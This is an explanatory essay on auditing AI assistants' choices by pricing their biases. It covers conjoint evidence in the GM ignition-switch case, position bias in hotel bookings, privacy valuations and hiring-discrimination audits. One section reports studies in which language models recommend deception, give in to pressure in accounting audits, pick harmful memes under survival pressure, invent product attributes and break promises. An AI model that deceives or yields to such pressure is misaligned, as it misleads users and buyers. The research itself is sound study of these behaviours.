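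American judges have disagreed about whether a conjoint survey can prove how much money somebody lost. The question comes up in patent disputes and in lawsuits by consumers who say a seller misled them.

One of the largest cases involved General Motors, which in February 2014 recalled cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position, stalling the engine and disabling safety systems. Law360 (2019) reported that the defect had been tied to dozens of deaths. Besides the claims for injuries and deaths, owners sued for economic loss, arguing that they had paid for a safe car and received one worth less.

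Their expert, Stefan Boedeker, ran a conjoint survey in which the descriptions of some cars disclosed a defect. From the answers, he estimated how much less consumers would have paid had they known. He assumed that General Motors would still have sold the same number of cars.

Judge Jesse Furman (2019) ruled in *In re General Motors LLC Ignition Switch Litigation* that Boedeker's survey could not prove the owners' loss. He considered the law of California, Missouri and Texas, which all limit this kind of compensation to the cost of repair or the loss in market value, whichever is less. Market value depends on what sellers will accept as well as what buyers will pay, and Boedeker had studied only the buyers.

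To explain why, he imagined a company that sells widgets for $100 and discovers a batch with a fault that costs $5 per widget to repair. A conjoint survey shows that consumers would pay $75 for a faulty widget. The company would repair the widgets and keep $95 from each $100 sale rather than sell them faulty for $75, so nobody would trade at the $75 price.

Boedeker's defence was that the defective cars had already been sold, so their number was settled. This argument has some merit, because demand alone is enough to work out the price at which the same number of cars would have sold if buyers had known about the defect. Furman called the issue close and listed more than a dozen decisions in which courts had accepted conjoint evidence. In a case against Kellogg, for example, the court accepted the evidence because the survey used real market prices and the calculation used the quantities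 actually sold. Furman thought this approach made sense in an ordinary labelling dispute, where a company would be willing to sell its juice as either "100% Fruit Juice" or "50% Fruit Juice", but not for a dangerous defect. But in a dispute over infant formula, a federal appeals court had rejected a survey because it measured how much consumers valued a label, not whether the label had raised the price.

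The owners settled for less than 1% of the more than $77 billion they originally claimed, according to Cornerstone Research's case summary, *In re General Motors LLC Ignition Switch Litigation*. General Motors' lawyers had hired Cornerstone, whose experts opposed the claim.

The ruling was about which losses the law of three states compensates, and it did not find that Boedeker had measured the buyers' valuations badly. In the widget example, a buyer pays $100 for a faulty widget that she would value at $75 if she knew about the fault. Her loss is $25 by her own valuation and $5 by the cost of repair. The right figure depends on what one wants to know, as it does when measuring an assistant's bias. A developer might care most about the cost of fixing the bias, a competitor about lost sales, and a user about ending up with the wrong flat.

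### Language models as stand-in consumers

Surveying people is slow and expensive, so some marketing researchers have tried asking language models the questions instead. Their results are also relevant to audits, because the studies compare the prices implied by models' answers with those implied by people's in the same kind of experiment.

In *Using LLMs for Market Research*, Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025) surveyed about 300 Americans in each of five studies of toothpaste, laptops and tablets, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer nearly identical questions as if it were a randomly selected customer. Many of the prices implied by the model's answers had the same sign as the human ones and were similar in size. Its prices for laptop storage and memory were 64% to 90% of the human ones. But its price for fluoride in toothpaste was $8.20, against $2.60 for people, and its price for pancake flavour was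 positive, although people would have paid about $7 to avoid it. Its price for a projector built into a laptop was $1,074, more than three times the human figure.

The researchers then trained the model further ("fine-tuned" it) on the answers from one human survey and tested it on another. After training on answers about ordinary laptops, its price for the projector was close to the human one, although the training data had not mentioned projectors. After training on answers about ordinary toothpaste, its price for the pancake flavour was correctly negative, but at −$2.40 it was not nearly negative enough. Training on laptops also made its prices for a tablet's brand, storage and memory less accurate. The projector result may be partly due to the model's age, since the newer GPT-4o came close to the human price without any fine-tuning.

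The model was much worse at reproducing differences between groups of customers. People earning under $50,000 and people earning over $150,000 valued a gigabyte of laptop memory about equally, at $17.80 and $19.40, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's figures were −$4.40 and $99.60. The $99.60 isn't a valid price, because the model's price coefficient for the richest customers was positive. Fine-tuning did not solve the problem. Men in the survey valued the MacBook brand at $50 less than Microsoft's and women valued it at $249 more, but the fine-tuned model's figures were $45 more and $57 more.

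Collecting more answers from a model does not remove such errors. Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models for Market Research*, started with 50 human answers about COVID-19 vaccines and added up to 1,000 answers from versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The error in the estimated preferences did not shrink as they added model answers, and for most of the models it grew. Adding human answers reduced the error.

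Their solution is to learn how the model's answers relate to human ones. They take a small set of questions that both people and the model have answered, and estimate

P(human choice | features of the options, model's answer)

*Large Language Models for Market Research* then uses this probability in place of the model's answer to each new question. If people chose vaccine A 60% of the time when the model had picked A in similar questions, a new "A" from the model counts as a 60% chance that a person would choose A, not as a certainty. With this correction, the researchers needed 24.9% to 79.8% less data for the same accuracy, while mixing the model's answers with people's without correction did not reduce the amount of data needed. The paper's published version discloses that OpenAI funded the work.

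George Gui and Olivier Toubia raise a more basic objection. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, language models make unintended assumptions about details that the question leaves out. If an experimenter changes only the price in a prompt, the model might assume that a more expensive product is better made, or that the shop is in an expensive area, so the experiment no longer isolates the effect of price. People make such assumptions too, which is why Allenby and colleagues want surveys to include all the important features.

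### Which objections apply to an audit

These studies use models to predict people, so any difference between the two is an error. An audit examines the model's own choices, and a difference from people may be what the auditor is looking for. Some of the criticisms therefore don't apply to audits, such as the objection that a model has never brushed its teeth. Brand and colleagues could calculate only rough standard errors, by treating each answer as if it came from a different consumer, but for an auditor, repeated answers from one model are a sample of the choices she wants to describe.

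In an audit, the poor results for groups of customers are findings about how a model treats its users. When GPT-3.5 Turbo played a customer earning less than $50,000, it declined to buy any laptop 95% of the time, compared with 49% for real people in that bracket. For customers earning over $150,000, it declined 34% of the time, compared with 47% for real people. An assistant that behaved like this would steer poorer users away from purchases that many of them would want to make. A test that forces a choice between two laptops would not show this, so audits, like market research, need a "buy nothing" option.

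Gui and Toubia's objection applies in part. An assistant that takes a high price as a sign of quality will presumably do so on a real website too, and that is part of the behaviour the auditor wants to measure. But a real page supplies many details that the model has to guess when given a short prompt. A price estimated from a sparse experiment may therefore reflect assumptions the assistant would never make in real use, so an auditor should test it with listings as detailed as the real ones.

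### Choosing a benchmark

An auditor can compare a model's choices with its user's wishes, people's average choices, a standard of rational choice, or a rule that a feature must have no effect. The table applies each comparison to the assistant that chooses between flats. All the figures are invented, including those for average people.

| Benchmark | What the auditor needs to know | Floor area (assistant: $12 per m²) | Badge (assistant: $40) |
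|---|---|---|---|
| The user's wishes | What this user would pay | $8 too low (user: $20) | $40 too high (user: $0) |
| Average human choices | What people in general would pay | $3 too low (average: $15) | $30 too high (average: $10) |
| Rational choice | Whether the choices are consistent | No deviation if consistent | No deviation if consistent |
| No effect | Why the feature should not count | Does not apply | $40 too high |

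The user's wishes are the most natural benchmark for an assistant that acts on the user's behalf, but they are also the hardest to measure. A conjoint survey usually collects only a dozen or so choices from each person, which is not many for estimating several prices. The answers are also subject to hypothetical bias, meaning that people tend to overstate what they would pay. An assistant that followed a user's survey answers would therefore probably spend more than the user wanted.

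Surveying more people makes the average more precise, but the average may describe hardly anyone. An assistant that valued the MacBook brand at $100, halfway between the men and the women in Brand and colleagues' survey, would be wrong by about $150 for the typical member of either group. People also have biases. If badges sway human tenants by $10, comparing the assistant with average human choices would leave out the first $10 of its bias. The problem is worse in hiring, where an assistant that copied the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study would match human choices perfectly and still prefer White-sounding names.

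A rational standard can be applied without knowing anyone's tastes. An assistant fails it by choosing a flat that is smaller, more expensive and otherwise identical to the alternative, or by changing its choice when the two listings swap places. The standard is therefore useful for catching the failures that leave a model without a valid price. An assistant that consistently pays $40 for a worthless badge still passes, because liking badges is not illogical.

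With a no-effect rule, hypothetical bias and differences between users no longer affect the comparison, and the auditor doesn't need a human survey. Justifying the rule is the difficult part. If it covered an expert's recommendation, it would count sensible advice as bias. The rule does hold for a name on a résumé, even if the user or most employers would prefer otherwise.

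## From a price to a judgement of severity

Once an auditor has chosen a benchmark, she can state a deviation in dollars, and it is tempting to treat those dollars as a measure of how bad the deviation is. Doing so relies on an argument with four steps:

1. The deviation has a price-equivalent.
2. The price-equivalent measures the harm the deviation does.
3. We can add up and rank harms once they are in money.
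4. So price-equivalents rank deviations by severity.

Many deviations have a price-equivalent, which measures how much money it takes to change a model's choice. These prices can be a poor guide to harm. When Cedro and colleagues asked what payment would make a model accept an inconvenience for its user, Llama 3.3 70B's price was €4.19 for making a hungry user wait another hour for food, but only €1.07 for a painful electric shock at half the user's pain tolerance. Mixtral 8x22B refused the shock even for €1,000 and accepted the hour of hunger for less than 10 cents. If these prices measured harm, the wait would be about four times as bad as the shock for Llama's users, but less than a ten-thousandth as bad for Mixtral's.

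With a bias such as list position, the price is not the harm even when it is perfectly accurate.

### A $12 bias that costs 30 cents

Suppose an assistant books one of two hotels that are identical except for their price and their place on the list. Let d be the price of the hotel listed first minus the price of the other, and let every value from −$120 to $120 be equally likely. First place is worth $12 to the assistant, about the average in the hotel audit, so it books the first hotel whenever d is below $12. An assistant that chose only on price would book it whenever d is below zero.

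The two assistants disagree only when the first hotel costs up to $12 more. That is $12 out of a range of $240, or 5% of bookings. In those bookings the user overpays by anything from nothing to $12, or $6 on average. The bias therefore costs the user 5% of $6, which is 30 cents per booking. For a bias worth w dollars, up to $120,

share of bookings changed = w / 240

user's average loss = (w / 240) × (w / 2) = w² / 480

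If w doubles, the assistant gets twice as many bookings wrong and the average mistake costs twice as much, so the user's loss quadruples. The second hotel's loss only doubles, because it loses the whole booking each time, however small the price gap. The table is based on the assumption that a booking earns a hotel $60 after costs.

| Value of first place | Bookings changed | Average overpayment in those bookings | User's loss, averaged over all bookings | Second hotel's loss, averaged over all bookings |
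|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 5% | $6 | $0.30 | $3 |
| $24 | 10% | $12 | $1.20 | $6 |
| $120 | 50% | $60 | $30 | $30 |

A small bias barely hurts the user because it changes the booking only when the two hotels are nearly as good as each other. The excluded hotel's loss is proportional to the bias, and at $12 it is ten times the user's. The two losses become equal only at $120, when the assistant books the first hotel regardless of price. The user's loss follows the same pattern as the waste caused by a small tax, which roughly quadruples when the tax doubles.

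The 30 cents also depends on the prices the assistant encounters. If the two hotels are always $10 apart, and each is the cheaper one half the time, a $12 bias changes half of all bookings and costs the user $5 on average. If they are always $15 apart, the bias changes no bookings. In the experiment by Baig and colleagues, the three possible prices were $60 apart. With two otherwise identical hotels at those prices, a $12 bias would affect the choice only when the prices were equal. The user would lose nothing, and the second hotel would lose one booking in six. To estimate harm from a price-equivalent, an auditor therefore has to know how close the alternatives are in real use.

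Random errors in the assistant's choices, if they are symmetrical and small compared with $120, leave the extra cost of the bias at 30 cents, but they also cost the user money themselves. Suppose an unbiased assistant's choices follow a logit model, and it picks the cheaper of two hotels 73% of the time when their prices differ by $10. Its mistakes cost the user about 69 cents per booking, more than twice as much as the bias, but they favour neither hotel. The user would therefore want the developer to fix the random errors first, while the second hotel would want the bias fixed first.

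### Adding up the losses

The first hotel gains what the second loses, so if we add up everyone's gains and losses in money, only the user's 30 cents remains. This total measures how much wealth the bias destroys, but not whether the assistant treated the second hotel unfairly, and we can't use arithmetic to decide which question to ask. Similarly, an employer loses little by always choosing the same one of two equally qualified applicants, but the other applicant loses a job.

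The second hotel's loss also depends on whether the same hotel is always listed second. If the website shuffles its list for every search, each hotel gains from the bias as often as it loses, though the user still pays the 30 cents. If one hotel is always second, it loses a tenth of its bookings, and it can't make up the loss elsewhere if every website uses the same model and order.

Affonso (2026) argues in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* that this uniformity makes a model's biases easier to exploit than people's, because a sales trick that works on a widely used model affects all its customers rather than only some shoppers. Affonso simulated a shopping platform with six sellers and an AI agent that chose products using a logit formula with fixed biases, based on published measurements of real models. The platform and the sellers learned by trial and error what earned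 them most. When both learned, consumer surplus, defined here as the quality of the chosen product minus its price, fell by 37.1%. It fell by 29.4% when position was the agent's only bias.

These losses are much larger than 30 cents on a hotel room, mainly because the simulated position bias was large enough to decide most choices. More surprisingly, consumers gained 9.6% when the sellers learned but the platform kept ranking products by quality, because the better sellers had higher margins and could spend more on promoting themselves. The agent had the same biases throughout, so the price-equivalent of first place, for example, was the same whether consumers gained or lost. The agent was a formula and not a real model, so the percentages are only illustrative, but it is plausible that the effect on consumers depends on the platform's conduct.

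Ranking biases by price can also give a different order from ranking them by total cost, because the number of decisions varies. The $12 bias costs users $30 million over 100 million bookings, while a $120 bias in an assistant that makes only 10,000 bookings costs them $300,000.

Rare harms are a harder problem because they will probably never occur in a choice experiment. Suppose that once in a million bookings an assistant sends the user's identity documents to a fraudster, at a cost of $100,000. The average cost is 10 cents per booking, a third of the cost of the position bias. An audit with 3,024 choices, the number Baig and colleagues collected from each model, would have a 0.3% chance of recording even one case. The average also doesn't show that one person bears the entire loss and may never recover from it, whereas a user can often cancel a badly chosen hotel.

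For the largest risks, economists calculate a price instead of observing choices. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* starts from the value American policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person. Few people could pay that much, so surveys of what people would pay would not produce this figure. The calculation assumes that the value of safety grows in proportion to the risk, and that the total value is the sum over individuals.

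### What people would pay to avoid AI harms

Another way to measure harm is to run the choice experiment on the people who would suffer it. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each made six choices between two imaginary subscriptions, with the option of taking neither. The subscriptions differed in price and in how the provider handled conversations.

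| Feature | Value of avoiding it, per month |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers read conversations | $11.20 |
| Answers contain sponsored content | $6.46 |
| The provider trains its model on conversations | $2.97 |

Users valued avoiding human review at $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks and $9.45 for tasks that weren't sensitive. Zou, of the company Profound, points out that public debate focuses mostly on training, although users care about it least of the three. But their ranking may reflect what they know as well as what they want, since about 60% didn't know whether their own assistant trained on their conversations.

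The estimates also leave out every choice in which the respondent took neither subscription, including refusals by people for whom no discount on offer was large enough to make them accept human review. And since nobody paid anything, the amounts may be too high, because people tend to overstate what they would pay when a choice is hypothetical.

Preferences can also be measured in time instead of money. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Pearce, Carter and colleagues, 2025) asked 802 Australians eligible for breast screening to choose between screening programmes that use AI. Screening in Australia is free, so the study measured preferences in days of waiting for results. Respondents would wait about 8 days longer for an AI whose training data represented all women instead of about half of them, and 28 days longer for a government-owned algorithm instead of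 one run for profit by an international company. The paper reports that they would also wait a week longer for a five-point gain in accuracy, defined as the share of radiologists the AI outperforms, but its published coefficients imply a little under four days.

Respondents would, on average, need their results 39 days sooner to accept AI reading the scans alone. The current wait is only 14 days, so no improvement in speed could compensate them. This average combines very different people. The coefficients imply about 2 days for the 40% of respondents who cared most about accuracy, and about 106 days for the 42% whom the researchers call "AI averse". Some people might also skip screening, and a missed cancer does far more harm than a few weeks' wait. Pearce and colleagues predict that participation among women who had been screened before would be 21.9% lower if the programme introduces AI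 at its current accuracy than if it waits for an AI that outperforms all radiologists.

Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, used real money. Their 610 participants could let an AI personalise a shopping task, which earned them more but might leak their data to a pricing algorithm. When participants knew the risk was 30%, about half used the AI, whether the risk was of a data leak or a random surcharge. When they knew only that the risk was between 10% and 50%, they were less likely to use the AI if they risked a leak than if they risked an equivalent surcharge. Participants later bid for a label that would reveal whether a new system was safe, under a random-price rule like Ding's that rewards honest bids. On average, they bid somewhat more than the label would add to their expected earnings.

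Neither those bids nor the $11.20 a month measures the value of privacy in general. The shopping experiment involved small stakes and a specific leak, while Zou's respondents imagined a permanent feature of a service they use for personal matters.

### Paying to avoid a harm, or being paid to accept it

The answer also depends on whether people are asked how much they would pay or how much they would have to be paid. *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (Winegar and Sunstein, 2019) surveyed 2,416 Americans. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep their data private, but would demand $80 a month to give access to it. The choice of figure therefore determines whether a privacy violation is judged a minor nuisance or a serious harm.

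Part of such a gap is simple economics. Suppose a person's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of her income y, and a harm lowers it by k. The most she would pay to avoid the harm, and the least she would accept to put up with it, are

most she would pay = y × (1 − e⁻ᵏ)

least she would accept = y × (eᵏ − 1)

With a monthly income of $3,000 and a small harm of k = 0.01, she would pay $29.85 or accept $30.15, so it hardly matters which question we ask. With k = 2, she would pay $2,594 but demand $19,167, because her income limits only what she can pay. For the worst harms, willingness to pay therefore depends more on people's budgets than on the harm.

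This can't explain the gap that Winegar and Sunstein found, because $5 is a tiny part of most people's income. By the same formulas, someone with $3,000 a month who would pay $5 should accept $5.01. A more likely explanation is that people feel the loss of something they consider theirs more strongly than the failure to gain it. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) reports a field experiment in which people likewise valued their privacy very differently depending on whether they were protecting it or selling it.

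The gap varies with the good. *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) found that people demanded, on average, about 3.3 times what they would pay, with smaller gaps for ordinary private goods than for public goods and things that nobody trades. Hypothetical questions alone did not explain the gap. For health care, *Valuing Healthcare Goods and Services* (2020) found an average ratio of 1.73, which varied with people's income and age. A hotel's place on a list is close to an ordinary commercial matter, but people rarely buy or sell privacy, honesty or equal treatment.

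As *What Is Privacy Worth?* points out, a standard conjoint experiment doesn't distinguish what people would pay to protect their data from what they would accept to give it away. With a linear price, the ratio of coefficients is the same in both directions, so Zou's $2.97 for keeping conversations out of training is both the premium for the protection and the discount that makes up for its absence. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) asked whether Americans would give access to their chatbot history for a premium subscription worth $200 a month, and they were generally unwilling. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because access could mean much more than training, and many people would not value the subscription at its full price.

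The figure an auditor should use depends on what the user is entitled to. If the provider owes its users confidentiality, the relevant amount is what would compensate them for losing it, but if confidentiality is an optional extra, it is what they would pay to have it. People have to settle what users are entitled to, by law or by argument, before any price can measure the harm.

### Whose dollars?

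In the formulas above, both amounts are proportional to income. A person who earns ten times as much would pay ten times as much to avoid the same loss of wellbeing. An auditor who ranks harms by willingness to pay will therefore rank a harm to rich users as more severe than an equal harm to poor ones.

The hotel audit contains a small version of this problem. Baig and colleagues had the models book for three imaginary travellers. First place on the list was worth $18.80 a night for a business traveller, $9.50 for a couple who cared about sustainability and $7.20 for a family on a budget. The models were more sensitive to price when booking for the family, which reduced the harm from the bias. By the formula for two identical hotels, the bias would cost the business traveller 74 cents per booking and the family 11 cents.

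The business traveller loses more money but may not lose more wellbeing, and an employer may be paying. If the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to income, as logarithmic utility implies, the family's loss is worse when the business traveller earns more than about seven times as much as the family. Cost-benefit analysts sometimes give more weight to poor people's dollars for this reason, but they can't derive the weights from the choices in an audit.

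The breast screening study avoided much of the income problem by using waiting time instead of money, because rich and poor people have the same number of days. However, a two-week wait is still much worse for someone who has found a lump.

### Putting a price on dishonesty

The harms discussed so far are at least partly about money. Some researchers have tested whether models will also give up honesty or break rules for gain. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which telling the truth costs the user between $1,000 and $100,000. For example, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise. They tested versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3, along with Gemini 3 Flash.

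When the open-weight models answered without reasoning first, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time, and tended to become less honest as the cost of honesty rose. The amount at which a model is equally likely to recommend honesty and deception could in principle serve as a price, but it would be unstable, because rewording the dilemma reversed many of the deceptive answers and few of the honest ones, reasoning made the models more honest, and they leaned towards whichever option came last. The experiment also measured what models recommend, which may differ from what they do.

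Even a stable price would measure what the user gains from a deception, not how much it harms someone else. If a model recommends silence once the user's raise exceeds $50,000, the price is $50,000 whether the colleague loses a little pride or a career.

Offering a model a reward can make it less willing to misbehave. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) had GPT-6 and Claude models carry out accounting audits while a partner of the audit firm or the client's chief financial officer pressed them to change their estimates. In half of the trials, that person also hinted at a career reward. The models gave in 52 times in the 1,484 trials with the hint, and 194 times in the 1,484 trials that had a neutral sentence instead. They seem to have treated the offer as a threat to the auditor's independence. This conflicts with the assumption behind a price-equivalent,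 which is that a large enough payment will offset the model's reluctance.

Other models gave in to pressure easily. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten models chose harmful memes 14.83 percentage points more often on average when they were under pressure to survive economically. The increase was 21.74 points for GPT-5.1 and 26.33 for Qwen3-235B. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), models acting as merchants under pressure to win sales invented product attributes in 43% to 93% of cases, despite instructions to be honest. Of six ways to phrase the instruction, only a warning that described the penalty to the merchant's reputation made a substantial difference. It lowered the rate to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Gemma and Llama models still invented attributes in 81% and 72% of cases. One could measure a merchant's dishonesty by the size of the penalty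 needed to stop it. That would help a marketplace set its fines, but it wouldn't measure how much the lies harm buyers.

A rate of dishonesty has similar limits. In the games of *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), models broke their public promises from 54% of the time (DeepSeek-v3.2) to 68% (Gemini 3 Flash). The study separates selfish lies from altruistic ones. This distinction matters a great deal for severity, but neither the overall rate nor a price would show it.

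### Scales that don't use money

The method fits best where a model repeatedly chooses among products for a user, some feature should not affect the choice, and the harm from each choice is small and mostly financial. Choices influenced by list position, badges or undisclosed advertising meet these conditions. Fraud, leaked medical records and physical injury do not, and an auditor can rate their severity without pricing them.

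Security teams already do something similar with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and labels them low, medium, high or critical. Its base score combines how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw with the damage to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. For AI, the OECD distinguishes hazards, which could lead to harm, from incidents, which have led to harm, and serious incidents, such as those in which somebody dies. *MemeEconomy* also uses ordered levels, and counts how often a model picks content from "Tier 5". *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) instead estimates how much utility models assign to honest and dishonest outcomes, and finds that models that value honesty more tend to lie less often. However, this utility scale measures a model's preferences and, like a price-equivalent, doesn't measure the damage a lie does.

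Ordered levels avoid the problem of income, since a broken arm gets the same rating however much the injured person earns. They can also take account of irreversible damage and of harm to people other than the user. But the ratings can't be added together. The labels don't show how many medium flaws are as bad as one critical flaw, and two flaws rated 5 are not equivalent to one rated 10. Somebody also has to decide where one level ends and the next begins, and raters may disagree. The scales don't automatically include the number of people affected, so a flaw's base score is the same whether ten computers or ten million run the software.

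An auditor can use both kinds of measure. She might first separate deviations that only make purchases slightly worse from those that can injure someone, expose private data or shut people out of jobs and housing. Money is a sensible unit for ranking the first group, as long as she uses the estimated losses of users and sellers (the 30 cents and the $3) rather than the $12.

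## What audits have found about race, sex and disability

Economists put prices on discrimination long before anyone audited a language model. Gary Becker, in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), measured prejudice by the money a person would give up to avoid dealing with a group. An employer with a discrimination coefficient of d acts as if a worker from that group cost more than the wage:

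perceived cost = wage × (1 + d)

If the wage is $20 an hour and d is 0.25, the employer acts as if the worker cost $25 an hour, and will pay up to that much for someone else who does the work equally well. The extra $5 is a price-equivalent, like the $40 for a badge on a flat. Lecture slides titled *Discrimination* describe similar behaviour in prejudiced co-workers, who act as if their own wage were lower when they work alongside the group, and in prejudiced customers, who act as if prices were higher when they buy from it.

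An employer's willingness to pay $5 an hour to avoid hiring a Black worker may not affect anybody's wages. Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* explains that employers without prejudice can profit by hiring the workers whom others avoid, and that enough such employers could eliminate the wage gap. Suppose half of all employers have a coefficient of 0.25, and the other half have no prejudice and can employ every Black worker. Black and White workers then earn the same, although half of the employers would still pay the $5. Competition does less to offset customers' prejudice, because an employer who ignores it may lose business.

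### Race and income in online dating

Researchers have also estimated how much extra income would offset race in dating. To do as well with White women as a White man who earns $62,500 a year, a Hispanic man would have to earn $77,000 more, a Black man $154,000 more and an Asian man $247,000 more, according to a table in Little India's *Racing for Dollars*.

These figures come from an early draft of a study that changed before publication. In the final version, *What Makes You Click?* (2010), Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely report the effects of race as changes in the probability that one user contacts another. They warn that any earlier result missing from both this paper and its companion, *Matching and Sorting in Online Dating*, had not proved robust. The income figures are therefore best treated as an illustration.

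The 2010 results also suggest why such figures would be fragile. The data cover 6,485 users of a dating site in Boston and San Diego, and record whether someone who viewed a profile then sent an email. A typical woman contacted a typical man of her own race 15.5% of the time. White women were 12 percentage points less likely to contact an Asian man than a White one. Raising a man's income from $35,000–50,000 to $150,000–200,000 added 8.9 points, too little to make up for the effect of race, and most of that gain came at the lower end of the range. Only 11.1% of the men reported earning more than $100,000, so an offset of $247,000 depends on very few of them.

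People's stated views on race did not always match their choices. In the sample, 80.3% of men and 54.7% of women said that a partner's ethnicity "doesn't matter". The men who said this showed no preference for their own race when they chose whom to contact, but the women who said it preferred their own race about as strongly as women who had asked for a partner of the same ethnicity. An auditor has a similar reason to observe a model's choices instead of asking it whether race matters.

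### Gaps, offsets and ratios

Audits of language models report three different quantities, all of which people call bias.

| Quantity | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in a money outcome | How much less pay a model proposes for one group | It leaves out people who get no offer |
| Compensating difference | How much more income, education or credit score would offset the attribute | It is large if the model gives little weight to the thing that does the offsetting |
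| Ratio of selection rates | How often a model picks one group relative to another | The same ratio can mean few lost jobs or many |

A price-equivalent is the amount of money that would offset a model's preference for one group over another. Hiring audits seldom report one, because résumés rarely state the pay a candidate wants. They usually report a gap in the salary a model suggests or a difference in how often it picks each group, and neither is Becker's discrimination coefficient.

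### Gaps in suggested pay

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked AI for advice on behalf of job candidates who were about to negotiate an offer and differed only in gender. In 6,000 open-ended requests that stated the candidate's gender, the recommended salary was $2,408 higher for men. In another 80,000 requests, only names and pronouns signalled gender, and the gap was $5,820. The two experiments used different prompts and tasks, so the larger gap does not show that names and pronouns have a stronger effect than an explicit statement.

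The $5,820 gap is an average over four models with very different gaps, including $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model answered 20,000 requests, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounts for about two thirds of the average, and the other three have a mean gap of about $2,460. Born and colleagues warn that the pooled figure depends on how one weights the models, and they put more emphasis on the finding that all four favoured men.

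A salary gap also leaves out much of the difference in advice. When the models ranked 25 negotiable terms, they gave higher priority to remote work and parental leave for women, and to stock options and relocation help for men. In the open-ended advice, 80% of mentions of childcare support were in advice to women and 89% of mentions of client work were in advice to men. The prompts contained nothing about children or preferences. One could estimate a dollar value for stock options, but parental leave is worth a lot to some candidates and nothing to others, so no single dollar figure would describe the whole difference in advice.

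The gap is also only in what a model recommends. A candidate who asks for $5,820 less will not necessarily earn $5,820 less, though later percentage raises can widen any difference in starting salary.

In the résumé audit by Keita and colleagues, the male versions received salary estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher than the female ones, but the versions differed in wording as well as in name. To imitate how people often describe men and women, the researchers might call a man "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". To separate the effects, they took 300 of the résumés and combined each kind of name and pronoun with each kind of wording. The more masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of four models when the model played an ordinary recruiter, and in one of four when it played a senior expert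 with training in fairness. Where the effect of name, title and pronouns was detectable, it made up roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

If an employer hid names and pronouns but left the descriptions alone, a large part of the gap would probably remain. Some of the descriptions, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women, could be relevant to pay, so part of the gap may not be discrimination. The five models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old.

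### How much would offset the attribute?

Mortgage lending provides an early example of a compensating difference. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang (2024) varied the race and credit score on otherwise identical loan applications. Black applicants needed a credit score about 120 points higher than White applicants to have the same chance of approval, but only about 30 points higher to get the same interest rate. The figures differ because race and credit score carry different weights in the two decisions, so a lender would need both to know how bad the bias was.

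For some models, no change in pay offsets the effect of another attribute. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash score freelance software developers for projects on a European marketplace. They created a profile for every combination of attribute values, 10,800 in all, and paired each with 16 project descriptions. The client's target rate was €400 a day, and the developers asked for between €300 and €500. Gemini marked developers down by 0.3 to 0.6 points out of 10 for asking too much, and also for asking too little, which it sometimes treated as a sign of inexperience. A lower rate therefore could not reliably make up for an attribute that reduced a developer's score.

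The average effects of sex and ethnicity were tiny. A female name raised the score by 0.002 points and an Arabic name by 0.001, and neither effect was statistically significant. By comparison, too little experience lowered the score by 2.25 points, and having no track record on the site lowered it by 1.2. Even if asking for €100 a day too much lowered the score by only 0.3 points, the effect of a female name would be worth less than €1 a day.

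But penalties can differ between candidates even when the average is close to zero. When everything else matched the project, an Arabic name lowered Gemini's score by 0.026 points. For candidates with Arabic names, the penalty for lacking experience was 0.071 points smaller, and the penalty for lacking any track record was 0.068 points larger. In total, an Arabic name raised an inexperienced candidate's score by about 0.045 points and lowered the score of an experienced candidate who was new to the site by about 0.094. These differences are small, but a single compensating amount would describe neither candidate. The model also relied more on demographic characteristics when it ranked profiles side by side than when it scored them one at a time.

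### How often models choose each group

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) is the largest comparison of models with human employers. The researchers generated résumés for 177 American occupations and added a short block stating each candidate's sex, race and disability status. Each of 29 models then made 70,800 choices between pairs of candidates. Because the candidates also differed in education, experience and skills, the researchers could use a logit model to estimate how much each characteristic affected the choices.

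In the table, a ratio of 1 means the choice is unaffected. The human figures come from a review of 169 experiments in which researchers sent employers fictitious applications. The model figures cover the 20 models that developers had trained to follow instructions.

| Comparison | Human employers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Women relative to men | 1.04 | 1.13 |
| Black relative to White candidates | 0.68 | 1.09 |
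| Disabled relative to non-disabled candidates | 0.59 | 0.94 |

On this evidence, the models favour Black candidates, whereas human employers penalise them, and the models are much less biased against disabled candidates than employers are. Every instruction-tuned model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. Some models favoured disabled candidates and others penalised them.

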